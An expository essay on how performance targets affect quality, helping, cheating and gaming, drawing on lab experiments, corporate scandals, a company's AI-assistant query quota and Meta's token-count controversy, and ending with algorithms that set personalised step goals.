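In a 1992 experiment, Stephen Gilliland and Ronald Landis asked people to choose stocks to invest in and gave them one goal for how many they selected and another for how good the stocks were. To judge a stock, participants had to look at its rating, past dividends, past profits and price trends, but they could easily count how many they had picked. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to reach the number. *Goal setting and worker motivation* attributes this to a general habit of attending to whichever goal is easier to measure.

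Time alone could produce much the same result. Suppose a clerk works 480 minutes a day, and a form takes six minutes to process with a proper check or four minutes without one. With no target, the clerk can check every form and finish 80. A target of 100 forces some shortcuts, even if the clerk remembers perfectly well that checking matters:

| Daily target | Forms checked properly | Forms rushed |
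|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 110 | 20 | 90 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 |

Raising the target by a quarter, from 80 to 100, halves the number of properly checked forms. Telling the clerk to finish 100 forms and check every one would not help, because that would take 600 minutes. A real clerk might work faster for a while, but the results of experiments that set two difficult goals at once probably reflect this lack of time as well as any narrowing of attention.

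Quality doesn't always fall when people have a reason to produce more. Condly et al. (2003) summarise an earlier meta-analysis of 47 studies, in which financial incentives had a correlation of 0.34 with the quantity of work and 0.08 with its quality, so quality barely changed on average. However, these studies concern pay rather than goals, and the average could include some jobs where quality rose and others where it fell.

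### Helping, safety and the Ford Pinto

Targets could also make people less willing to help each other. Wright describes a laboratory experiment in which people checked order forms with an easy, moderate or difficult goal. Some received a flat rate and others a bonus for reaching the goal. An actor posing as a co-worker then asked them how to do the task. People who were highly committed to their goal and stood to earn a bonus helped much less. Committed people on a flat rate still helped fairly often, as did people who didn't care much about the goal.

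People stopped helping only when they were both committed to a goal and offered a bonus, which suggests that they were protecting their pay rather than failing to notice the person asking. An ordinary workplace example is a supervisor who won't lend a truck because the loan would show up in their own monthly costs.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. According to *Goal setting and worker motivation*, researchers have studied most of the harms of goals only in laboratories, and reports from the field tend to be case studies or anecdotes. One of the few comparisons across companies concerns short-term profit targets. Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang found in 2005 that companies that frequently issued quarterly earnings guidance were more likely to meet or beat analysts' expectations but invested less in research and development. We would expect this if managers focused on quarterly results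 and neglected the long term. But these companies may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more impatient shareholders.

The Ford Pinto is critics' usual example of a company neglecting safety to meet its goals. In the late 1960s Ford was losing customers to foreign makers of small cars, and its executive Lee Iacocca called for a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000," ready for sale in 1970. *Goals Gone Wild* argues that these goals and the tight deadline led managers to sign off on safety checks that nobody had performed. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with less than ten inches of space to absorb a crash, and the car could catch fire when hit from behind. By this account, Ford met its goals for weight, price and speed to market at the expense of safety, which had no numerical target.

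The Pinto case is a vivid illustration, but it can't prove that the goals caused the design. There is no comparable company that built the same car without the slogan, and Ford would have faced the same competition and pressure on costs anyway. Critics also chose the Pinto because it went wrong, just as business writers choose companies whose stretch goals succeeded.

The critics also say that executives discovered the hazard, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair, and left the design alone. Narrowed attention would not explain that decision, because the executives would have known about the hazard. The calculation itself is also in dispute. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that the famous document was written for the safety regulator and dealt with rollovers in American cars generally, rather than with rear-end collisions in the Pinto.

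### Adding the missing aim

Defenders of goal setting can accept much of this evidence and still argue that goals are supposed to narrow attention. An air traffic controller who gave equal attention to everything in the room would be dangerous. On this view, if a goal for quantity leads people to neglect quality, the manager forgot to ask for quality and should add it.

Terborg and Miller (1978), in *Motivation, behavior, and performance*, hired 60 people to assemble toys and gave each person no goal, a quantity goal of nine finished models, or a quality goal of ten out of a possible twelve points from a rater. Goals affected both how many models people made and how well they made them, while paying by the piece affected only the number. Audia, Kristof-Brown and colleagues (1996), in *Relationship of Goals and Microlevel Work Processes to Performance*, had trained observers watch people do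 another assembly task, and found that the way people worked depended on whether their goal was for quantity or quality. People evidently can aim for quality when asked, though Terborg and Miller's workers didn't have to pursue both goals at once.

*Influence of Feedback Specificity and Simultaneous Goals on Task Performance* (Furst, 1989) reports an assembly experiment in which everyone had one goal for quantity and another for quality, but some received more precise feedback than others. Precise feedback on one goal didn't draw attention away from the other, although one theory had predicted it would. Precise feedback about quality led to better work, while precise feedback about quantity made no difference to output. Since nobody had a quantity goal alone, the experiment can't show how much the quality goal helped, but it suggests that a second goal needs its own clear feedback.

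This remedy failed in the stock-picking experiment, where people gave up their quality goal when both goals became hard. *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement* reviews similar research on competing goals, which found that if the harder of two goals looks out of reach, people abandon it and make sure of the easier one. Using a spreadsheet task, Aline Masuda and colleagues found in 2014 that people with both a learning goal and a performance goal did better than people with only a learning goal, except when both goals were specific and difficult.

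People also rank their goals, whatever a manager intends. In *Working Harder, Working Smarter, or Doing Both?*, Woodwark (2015) had business students run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds. The market was deregulated after the eighth round, so players who stopped learning were likely to be left with an outdated strategy. Some students were assigned a learning goal, some a performance goal and some both, but most concentrated on performance whatever their assignment. Those who kept both goals in view did better, especially if they did so early on, though they may have been better players to begin with. The assigned goals give stronger evidence because Woodwark assigned them at random, and the students who did best had been given both goals with the emphasis on learning. A manager who adds a second aim may therefore have to stress it more than the numerical target, which people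 will pursue anyway.

Another approach is to count only work that meets a quality standard toward the target. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for combining output standards with piece-rate pay, gave workers no credit for units that failed its quality standard and made them responsible for correcting defects. This only works for faults that an inspector can find, and it gives workers no reason to help a colleague.

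### When the missing aim leaves no record

None of these experiments used a target set by software, so applying their findings to apps and automated workplaces is inference. Software can calculate a target only from recorded data. A warehouse scanner can register a parcel but not the two minutes someone spent showing a new colleague where to find it. A supervisor on the floor might see that and make allowances, but the software can't account for the time unless someone enters it.

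Goal shielding suggests that people using a health app would first neglect other ways of getting fit, such as strength training, that may add little to a cardio score. A progress ring on the wrist could make this worse by reminding the wearer of the goal all day, or the wearer might stop noticing it. Researchers could test whether other exercise declines by recording it before and after people get a target.

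There is some reason not to expect much harm on average, since Epton and colleagues found a small but positive effect on related outcomes. But that average is weak evidence about a warehouse, where the neglected outcome may be someone else's safety.

Adding targets to a dashboard helps only with things the software can measure reasonably well. If the dashboard shows an exact count of parcels next to a vague quality rating, Gilliland and Landis's result suggests that workers under pressure will prioritize the count. If a scanner can detect wrong items, the employer can copy Lincoln Electric and count only correct ones. For work the software can't usefully record, such as helping a colleague or mopping up a puddle, the employer can still set the target low enough to leave time for it. For the clerk, that means 80 forms rather than 100.

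## Do targets make people cheat or game the measure?

A clerk who can properly check 80 forms a day but has a target of 100 has options besides rushing. The clerk could cheat by finishing 80 and reporting 100, or game the measure by picking out the shortest forms and leaving the long ones. Gaming would make the count a worse measure of the work, but a manager who looks only for lies wouldn't find it because every entry in the log would be true.

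For a long time, researchers who studied goals paid little attention to cheating or gaming the measure. In a typical goal experiment, the researchers count the output themselves, so participants have no results to misreport.

### Claiming a ninth word

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates a word-making task and let them mark their own work. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. Some were told to do their best. The rest had a goal of nine words a round, which only about the top tenth of pilot participants had reached. Some of the students with the nine-word goal also earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

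Afterwards the students checked their words with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. They had plenty of time, and the experimenters left the room. Students who had been offered a bonus paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. Workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But an extra final round gave each student a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

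| | Do your best | Goal, no bonus | Goal and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims after making exactly eight words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Students with a goal lied mostly about near misses. Some students lied in some rounds and admitted falling short in others. They had made 7.46 valid words on average when they lied and 5.00 when they told the truth. Schweitzer and colleagues say this is because a small lie is easier to excuse and a near miss hurts more, much as missing a flight by two minutes feels worse than missing it by two hours.

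The students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them. Careless counting could explain some of the false claims, but it should also lead students to understate their results. In the do-your-best group, overstatements and understatements were about equally common.

Most students with goals never lied, even though the cash was in front of them and nobody was watching. Only one student took a dollar for a round they had admitted missing. Others first falsely claimed the ninth word and then paid themselves for it. They seem to have used the false claim as an excuse for taking the money.

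The percentages in the table represent only six, ten and sixteen people, and Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. With the more usual two-sided test, the result for goals with a bonus is still significant, but the result for goals without one isn't (p is about 0.1). So the experiment is fairly good evidence that a goal with money attached encourages lying, but only suggestive evidence that a goal alone does. The goals didn't clearly raise output, perhaps because one minute leaves little room to try harder.

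### One hard goal after another

People at work usually get one goal after another. In *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (2014), David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez tested the effects of this over five rounds of problem solving. They randomly assigned 159 undergraduates consistently high, consistently low, rising, falling or do-your-best goals. According to the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*, students earned $1 for each goal they met, reported their own scores and threw away their worksheets, which the researchers had secretly coded.

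Students with high goals throughout and students with falling goals falsified their scores more than the others did. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* adds that the effect of high goals grew as the rounds went on. One explanation is that people with hard goals miss more of them and so have more chances to lie. But starting with hard goals seems to have mattered. Falling goals led to more cheating than rising ones, and missed goals can't easily explain that, because both sequences mix hard and easy rounds.

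Welsh and Ordóñez explain this by depletion, the idea that self-control is a limited supply that hard goals use up. Students reported feeling more drained after high goals, and those reports statistically accounted for some of the cheating. Psychologists have become much more doubtful about depletion since then, so the finding about cheating is easier to believe than this explanation for it. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same test of depletion on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Those laboratories used short computer tasks rather than a run of demanding goals, so the students' reports of feeling drained may still help explain the cheating.

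In *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, Keith (2018) repeated and extended the American experiment with 101 participants. They did five rounds of a search task with do-your-best, constantly high or rising goals, and half knew from the start how the goals would change. Keith did not find the expected effects on cheating. However, participants with rising goals considered them less fair and felt less committed to them, especially in the later rounds, and these effects were medium to large.

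This result weakens the case against goals, though perhaps not by much. With about 34 people for each kind of goal, an experiment would detect a gap as large as 10.5% versus 30.2% only about half the time. Keith also had no group with falling goals, which was one of the two groups that cheated most in the original study.

Later experiments suggest that the kind of goal affects how much people cheat. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) compares learning goals with performance goals, which it calls outcome goals. In one of its experiments, described in Jumbomag's *How to Set Goals That Lessen the Temptation to Cheat* (2020), 231 university students solved three rounds of anagrams. In the last round they only had to tick a box beside each anagram they said they had solved. Across laboratory and field studies, people with learning goals were less dishonest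 than people with outcome goals and performed just as well. Harder outcome goals made the dishonesty worse. Welsh and colleagues think outcome goals make people concentrate on avoiding failure. People with learning goals may also cheat less simply because ticking a false box doesn't help them learn.

Researchers also disagree about whether people who cheat are more committed to their goals than people who don't. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated to disengage*, argue that high goals change people's moral reasoning as well as their desire for a reward. On this view, someone committed to a high goal finds reasons why the usual rules don't apply. But in the 2004 experiment, students who lied were no more committed to the goal than students who didn't. If commitment made cheating more likely, managers would face a trade-off, because goals also need commitment to work.

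### Sears and Wells Fargo

Outside the laboratory, a target usually comes with pay, threats and a particular level of supervision, so when people cheat, it is hard to tell which of them caused it.

In the early 1990s the American retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they responded by selling customers unnecessary repairs. Investigators for California's regulators posed as customers and received unnecessary repairs on 34 of 38 visits. Schweitzer and colleagues write that the regulators found unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, but that figure covers only the undercover visits, not all of Sears's repairs. Edward Brennan, Sears's chairman, conceded that the company's goal-setting process "created an environment where mistakes did occur."

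The quota was only part of that environment. Service advisers earned commission on what they sold, and Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School wrote in 1994 that they could lose working hours or be transferred if they missed their quotas. Most customers also couldn't tell whether their cars needed new springs. When the scandal broke, Sears stopped paying the advisers commission, so its managers evidently thought commission had contributed to the problem.

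At Wells Fargo, an American bank, managers wanted each household to have eight of the bank's products. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank fired about 5,300 employees over sales practices that included opening accounts for customers who hadn't asked for them, and it later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. In an investigation that the bank's independent directors published in 2017, employees who had broken the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than bonuses, although the directors thought the bonuses had contributed. Supervision was also weak, because the department responsible for the branches largely policed itself. The bank had abolished its branch sales goals by the end of 2016.

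People outside sales also cheat on targets. In 2014, leaders in the US health service for veterans created a fake waiting list that met a demanding target for waiting times, according to *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016).

To find out how much of the lying was due to pay, Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon compared three pay schemes in 2010, again using anagrams. Participants earned a bonus for reaching a target, a fixed amount per word or a prize for doing better than other people. All three schemes gave them a financial reason to lie, but they lied more when they had a target. They produced about the same amount under each scheme.

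A likely reason is that one false word can earn the whole bonus when there is a target, but only one word's pay when people are paid per word. Science Trends' *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, a summary of the 2019 research, criticises goals for this reason. An employer who wants to keep a bonus could pay it out for progress instead of all at one threshold.

There is less evidence about threats. Marie Mitchell, who researched cheating while at the University of Georgia, found that people cheat when they feel they have no other way to meet expectations. She argues that pressure makes people angry, and anger makes them look after their own interests. An impossible target could make people feel this way even without a bonus, which is consistent with what Wells Fargo's employees said. But people under the most pressure often have other problems at work too,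 so this evidence is weaker than evidence from experiments that assign goals at random.

The students in the 2004 experiment believed that nobody could check their answers. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that goals may not increase cheating much where other people can see the results. In a warehouse with scanners at every station, a worker can't easily lie about the number of parcels but may still find ways to make each one count for more.

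### The argument of 2009

The experiments were part of a bitter argument among management scholars. By 2009, decades of evidence supported goal setting, but *Goals Gone Wild* argued that its advocates had overstated the benefits and largely ignored the harm.

The article listed scandals at other companies besides Sears. In the late 1980s, Miniscribe employees shipped customers bricks instead of disk drives to meet shipping targets. In 1993, Bausch and Lomb employees reported sales that never took place. The critics acknowledged that lax supervision, bonuses and a weak ethical culture make such behaviour more likely. But they insisted that cheating is a systematic result of hard, specific goals, and that companies can't prevent it just by firing a few bad employees.

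The critics' more interesting argument was that goal researchers had mostly studied simple tasks with one clear measure and little opportunity to cheat, and then reported that goals worked. They added that these researchers had met their own narrow goal of publishing many papers at the expense of broader ones, such as rigour and good advice for managers.

Locke and Latham (2009) replied in the same issue of *Academy of Management Perspectives* with *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* They said the critics' article relied largely on anecdotes and selected "war stories", cited research selectively and contained no new studies. They wrote of the 2004 experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. The dispute became quite personal, and CBS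 News quoted a line telling the critics to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind."

The critics replied in August in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that the cheating result wasn't typical and said this was their point, because so few researchers had given people a chance to cheat. They denied relying only on anecdotes and listed controlled experiments on risk-taking, dishonesty and narrow attention. They also said their opponents had quoted them out of context by treating a line about using goals "only in the narrowest of circumstances" as their own recommendation. In their earlier article, they had attributed that view to two other psychologists, though they had also called their own approach consistent with it.

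Ordóñez and colleagues argued that anecdotes should prompt caution and further research even though they prove nothing. They compared goals to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that passed its trials and went on sale in 1999. Reports of heart attacks followed, and American pharmacists filled more than 80 million prescriptions before the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. They also added a new anecdote about General Motors, whose executives wore pins with the number 29 in 2002 because they wanted 29% of the American market. The company offered interest-free loans to reach that share, lost money on cars, and filed for bankruptcy in June 2009.

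The Vioxx comparison is a good one, but it also supports the other side, because the manufacturer withdrew the drug after a controlled trial confirmed the danger. Nobody knows what General Motors would have done without the pins, and the Ford Pinto story has the same weakness. Latham and Locke's *Science and Ethics* (2009) closed the exchange in the same issue, and its subtitle is a question about what should count as evidence against goal setting.

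Like the 2004 experiment, later experiments by other researchers found more cheating with hard performance goals, at least when people are paid for results and report their own scores. Keith's result shows that this doesn't always happen. Experiments have also supported the critics' suggestion that learning goals are safer.

The critics were also partly right that the benefits were overstated. Epton and colleagues' stricter estimate of 0.34 is lower than earlier ones but still shows a clear benefit. Laboratory work can't settle whether the harm outweighs the benefit in ordinary workplaces, where most people with targets don't create fake accounts. The critics had asked for tests by independent researchers on several continents, but much of the later evidence of cheating comes from Ordóñez, Welsh and their collaborators. Keith was independent, as was Cadsby's group in Canada.

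### The warning label

The critics ended their original article with a "warning label", ten questions that a manager should ask before setting a goal. In shortened form, they are:

1. Is the goal so specific that it leaves out something important?
2. Is it too hard, and what will happen to people who miss it?
3. Who sets it?
4. Does its time horizon encourage short-term thinking?
5. How might it affect the risks people take?
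6. How might it encourage unethical behaviour?
7. Can it allow for differences in ability and circumstances and still be fair?
8. How will it affect the organisation's culture?
9. Are people already motivated by the work itself?
10. Would a learning goal suit the situation better than a performance goal?

These are sensible questions, and Wells Fargo's managers would have struggled to answer several of them. The label is weaker as advice about cheating. It recommends that leaders set a good example, that supervision be strong and that cheaters stand to lose far more than they gain. Locke and Latham had given much the same advice in 2006, telling companies to establish controls, have the chief executive model ethical behaviour and fire offenders. *Goals Gone Wild* called that advice often untested and probably too optimistic, but it reported no test of its own label either.

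### Two tasks and one count

Stronger supervision can catch people who lie, but it does less to stop people from meeting the target with real work that isn't very useful.

Economists usually explain this with a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. A worker has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The worker gets tired from the total amount of work, whichever task it goes into. In one of the paper's examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to teach what is on the test and spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking.

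Suppose a worker on a computer helpdesk has eight hours a day to divide between answering requests, which the software counts, and writing guides that prevent future requests, which nobody counts. The employer needs both, and each task has diminishing returns, so let the value of each be 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it. Four hours on each task is worth 20 + 20 = 40, while eight hours of answering requests is worth only 28.3.

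| Arrangement | Hours on requests | Hours on guides | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 4 | 4 | 40.0 |
| Bonus for every request | 8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Bonus for reaching 5 hours' worth of requests | 5 | 3 | 39.7 |
| Flat salary, worker idle half the day | 2 | 2 | 28.3 |

On a flat salary, this worker has no reason to prefer either task and may as well split the day as the employer asks. With a bonus of even a cent per request, an hour of answering pays more than an hour of writing guides. The worker therefore answers more requests and stops writing guides, which leaves the employer worse off.

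Real people take some pride in their work and would not abandon half of it for a cent. But the model explains why an employer might reasonably pay no bonus for a task it can measure perfectly. The better the employer can measure one task and the worse it can measure the other, the more careful it should be about paying a bonus for the first.

The conclusion assumes that people will work without a bonus. In the table, a worker on a flat salary who does nothing for half the day is worth exactly as much as one who spends all eight hours on requests. If people would idle for more than half the day without a bonus, the bonus is the better choice despite the distortions it causes.

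Holmström and Milgrom studied pay that rises with each unit of output. A target can do less damage, because the worker has no financial reason to continue after reaching it. If reaching the target takes five hours of requests, the worker has three hours left for guides, and the employer loses almost nothing. A target that took all eight hours would do as much harm as the bonus for every request.

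So far, the helpdesk worker has only neglected the guides, which is the problem of unrecorded work from the previous section. Gaming adds a third activity, which raises the count but is worth nothing. Suppose a real request takes ten minutes, so the worker can close 30 in five hours. The worker could instead ask colleagues to send in questions they already know the answers to, and close each one in a minute. The worker would then reach the target in half an hour, and the software would count the 30 requests the same way as real ones.

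Gaming can cost an employer a lot of money even when every sale is real. In a 2014 paper, Ian Larkin studied salespeople at a large software company who earned a higher commission rate the more they sold in a quarter. They gave customers bigger discounts to close deals in whichever quarter was better for their commission. Larkin estimated that this cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

### Two hundred queries a month

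Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, could study gaming more directly because they had the text of what employees typed. They worked with a large Chinese maker of medical devices, which opened an internal AI assistant to its office and sales staff on March 1, 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. It let a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes, instead of the 40 to 60 minutes it took to search by hand. Even so, only 14.8% of employees had tried it by the end of the month.

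On March 31 the chief executive's office made using the assistant compulsory, ordering about 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failure. The software showed employees their running total but had no part in choosing the quota, so these results can only hint at what happens when AI sets the target.

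The quota did get people to try the tool. Another 31.2% of employees used it for the first time in April and 9.1% in May, and by the end of June 59.1% had tried it. All the branches got the quota at once, so there is no comparison group, but such a sudden jump is hard to explain any other way. Still, about four in ten employees hadn't sent a query after three months, despite the threat of a fine.

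Those who did use it aimed for the quota. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month, but 7% or 8% in the last few days, as people hurried to reach the quota. 31% of the queries either repeated, word for word, one that the same person had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

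That 31% is a rough measure of gaming. It can include queries from people who repeated a question to get a better answer, or who would have chatted with the assistant about personal matters anyway. It can also miss gaming, because an employee could ask a sensible question about a product without needing the answer, and Gong and colleagues would count it as a good query. They used a language model to sort the queries, and it agreed well with human judges on a sample of 1,000, but neither a model nor a judge can tell from the text whether the employee wanted the answer.

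### Halving the quota

After three months, branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and headquarters lowered the quota to 100 without anyone having looked at the queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, which caused some confusion. Of the 42 branches that Gong and colleagues analysed, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 kept enforcing 200 until at least December.

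This muddle let Gong and colleagues compare employees whose branch had switched with employees in the same month whose branch hadn't. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of branches would otherwise have developed in the same way. That seems plausible, since they had similar staff and similar trends in AI use before the switch, although nobody assigned the branches at random.

The lower quota reduced the average employee's total by 28.7 queries a month, or 30%. This is much less than 100 because the average includes the many people who sent few queries or none. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 28.7, and their share of all queries fell from 31% to 18%. More people also continued after reaching the quota, and the share of totals at least 10% above it rose from 5% to 25%. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month.

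The estimated loss of 2.7 useful queries a month could easily be due to chance. The true loss could also be larger, since the margin of error runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 6. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew and came close to statistical significance. The lower quota clearly removed a lot of junk queries, but it may have removed some useful ones too.

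Monthly sales rose by 7% among the salespeople, the only employees whose individual results Gong and colleagues could see. There were just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the margin of error puts the rise between roughly 1% and 14%. The researchers still found a rise when they left out any one branch.

Even so, 7% is surprisingly large. If salespeople also dropped about 29 queries a month and each took five minutes, they would save less than two and a half hours, or between 1% and 2% of their working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople may also have used the assistant better, or no longer had to take time from selling at the end of the month to fill their query quota, but they couldn't separate these explanations. It would be unwise to expect a similar gain elsewhere until a study at a second company finds one.

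This case shows that a company can keep a target and reduce the gaming by lowering it. The managers lowered the quota to 100 in response to complaints about the workload, without knowing that nearly a third of the queries were repeated or off-task. The case doesn't show that 100 is the right number, or that the company should have started there. A quota of 100 might have brought in as many new users in April with fewer junk queries, or it might have brought in fewer users.

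### Dropping the measure

Some technology companies have had similar trouble with AI use. AI companies measure and charge for use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. In 2026 Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, described developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately wasted tokens to raise their usage figures, a practice employees call tokenmaxxing. An engineer at Meta had built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used.

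In a September 2026 memo, Meta told its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact." The technology news site The Information reported the memo on September 2. According to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), WIRED then confirmed the memo with three employees and reported that Meta's new performance review guidelines no longer mention "usage of AI" as a criterion. The guidelines instead say that results "can be supported by AI or other means."

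It is disputed whether this was a real change. A Meta spokesperson called it a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. Some employees disagree. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that token use was among hundreds of figures in Meta's performance system, and that in April the company's technology chief had already told staff that it did not measure impact. Both accounts could be true, since a company can track a figure without basing ratings on it. But employees who see a figure in the performance system may reasonably assume that it counts. If they do, it works as a target even if no manager meant it to.

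Gaming may not have been the only reason for the change, because tokens are also expensive. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* notes that Google had reportedly restricted Meta's supply by June, but that Meta was still encouraging staff to try Hatch, an AI agent that uses more tokens than an ordinary chatbot. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* reported that Microsoft also limited its engineers' spending when it told them that maximising AI use was not the aim.

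Meta also had less to lose than the medical-device company by dropping the measure. The best argument for a quota on AI use is that it gets people to try a tool they would otherwise ignore, but according to the memo, AI agents already helped with 93% of Meta's code changes.

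## How does software calculate a target for a person?

Software that sets targets calculates a number from records of what people have done, whereas the managers who halved the query quota did not look at the queries. Language models that draft goals in words work differently from this software. Whoever designs the calculation decides its purpose, such as more walking or higher profits, and the person who gets the target might have chosen something else.

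### Ranking a person's recent days

One of the simplest methods uses only the person's own recent behaviour. *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* (Adams, Sallis and colleagues, 2013) tested a percentile rule, which ranks a person's last nine days by step count and takes a value a little above the middle as the next day's target.

Suppose someone's step counts for the last nine days, from lowest to highest, are 4,000, 4,500, 5,000, 5,200, 5,500, 6,000, 6,300, 7,000 and 9,000. The rule uses the 60th percentile, and sixty percent of nine is 5.4, which rounds up to 6, so the sixth value, 6,000, becomes the target. The next day's count then replaces the oldest of the nine, and the software ranks them again. If the oldest count was 4,000 and the person now walks 8,000 steps, the target rises to 6,300. If the oldest count was 9,000 and the person walks only 1,000 steps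 because of illness, the target falls to 5,500.

A rank is less sensitive than an average to one unusual day. If the 9,000-step day had been a 20,000-step day, the average would have risen from 5,833 to 7,056, but the target would still be 6,000.

The rule controls how often people meet their target rather than maximising their steps. If tomorrow is much like the past nine days, its step count is equally likely to land in any of ten places when ranked among those nine counts. Four of those places are above the target, which is the sixth-lowest count, so the person should meet it about 40% of the time. The idea comes from research on learning, where trainers reward small advances towards a final behaviour. Here the researchers chose 10,000 steps on at least five days a week as that behaviour.

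Researchers randomly assigned 20 inactive, overweight adults to adaptive step targets or a fixed target of 10,000 steps a day for six months. After statistical adjustment, the adaptive group increased their daily steps by 2,728 and the fixed group by 1,598. The adaptive group met their targets on 58% of days, compared with 22.5% for the fixed group, but both groups reached 10,000 steps equally often. The adaptive group also earned $1 each time they met a target, while the fixed group got gift cards for uploading their data. The adaptive group's larger increase could therefore have come from the targets, the money or both.

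To separate the effect of the target from the effect of reward timing, Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, assigned each of 96 adults a fixed or adaptive target and immediate or delayed rewards. People with the fixed target improved slightly more at first, though that could have been chance. But their gains faded more than twice as fast, and after 110 days people with adaptive targets were walking 1,030 more steps a day. Immediate $1 rewards added 746 steps a day on average.

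A larger trial, *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022), followed 512 people for a year. The odds that someone did any brisk walking on a given day rose 2.34-fold with adaptive targets and 1.66-fold with fixed ones. The number of brisk minutes depended more on when people received their financial rewards. People with immediate rewards added about 16.5 minutes a day, as did the subgroup who also had adaptive targets, compared with 9.9 for people with delayed rewards. A later analysis, *The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions*, reports that adaptive targets were most effective at getting people to do any brisk walking in less walkable neighbourhoods, and that the advantage disappeared in the most walkable ones.

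These trials are reasonably good evidence that an adaptive target works better over months than a fixed target of 10,000 steps. But 10,000 is a weak comparison, because inactive people miss it on most days. SamenGezond, a Dutch health app, starts everyone at 2,000. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* (Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when the app offered users the chance to change their target. Of those who replied, 236 let the software calculate a target, 230 chose their own and 933 kept the default.

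The software took the value just below the middle of a user's daily step counts from the last four weeks and kept it between 2,000 and 8,000 steps. For the nine days above, that method would give a target of 5,200 instead of 6,000. Compared with similar users who hadn't replied or hadn't received the offer, people with calculated targets gained 4,315 steps a week and people who chose their own gained 3,793. Those who kept the default gained 1,759, so some of the improvement was probably due to the reminder or to the sort of people who answer such an email.

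The calculated targets seemed to do little for the most active users, whose targets averaged 7,061 steps. These targets may have been too easy to make a difference, like the easy goal in the library experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that they were too hard, but that seems unlikely, because people already reach any value below their own median on at least half of their days. The most active users did somewhat better when they chose their own targets, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The least active users did better with calculated targets than with ones they chose, and the evidence for this difference is stronger, though still borderline. Users also picked their own group, so only a randomised trial could settle either question.

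### Predicting how a person will respond

A percentile rule uses only a person's past activity. A more ambitious method estimates how that person responds to targets and chooses the ones that should produce the most activity. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018) tested this method in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, using CalFit, an iPhone app they had built. Each week, the software fitted a model to the person's past steps and targets, including how much meeting one target raised the chance of meeting later ones. It then searched for the series of targets predicted to produce the most steps.

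Suppose the model predicts that someone given a target of 8,000 steps a day would walk 6,900 a day this week, but would miss the target so often that they walked only 6,000 a day next week. With a target of 7,000, it predicts they would walk 6,700 a day this week and 6,600 next week. The software picks 7,000 because the predicted average over the two weeks is higher, at 6,650 steps a day rather than 6,450.

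In the 2016 trial, 64 university staff got either CalFit's targets or a fixed target of 10,000 steps a day for ten weeks. Both groups ended up walking less than in the first week, when everyone had the same easy targets and, the researchers suspect, more enthusiasm. The average fell by 390 steps a day in the CalFit group and by 1,350 in the other. The difference was 960 steps, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 1,830. In the last week, people met 34% of CalFit's targets and 19% of the fixed ones.

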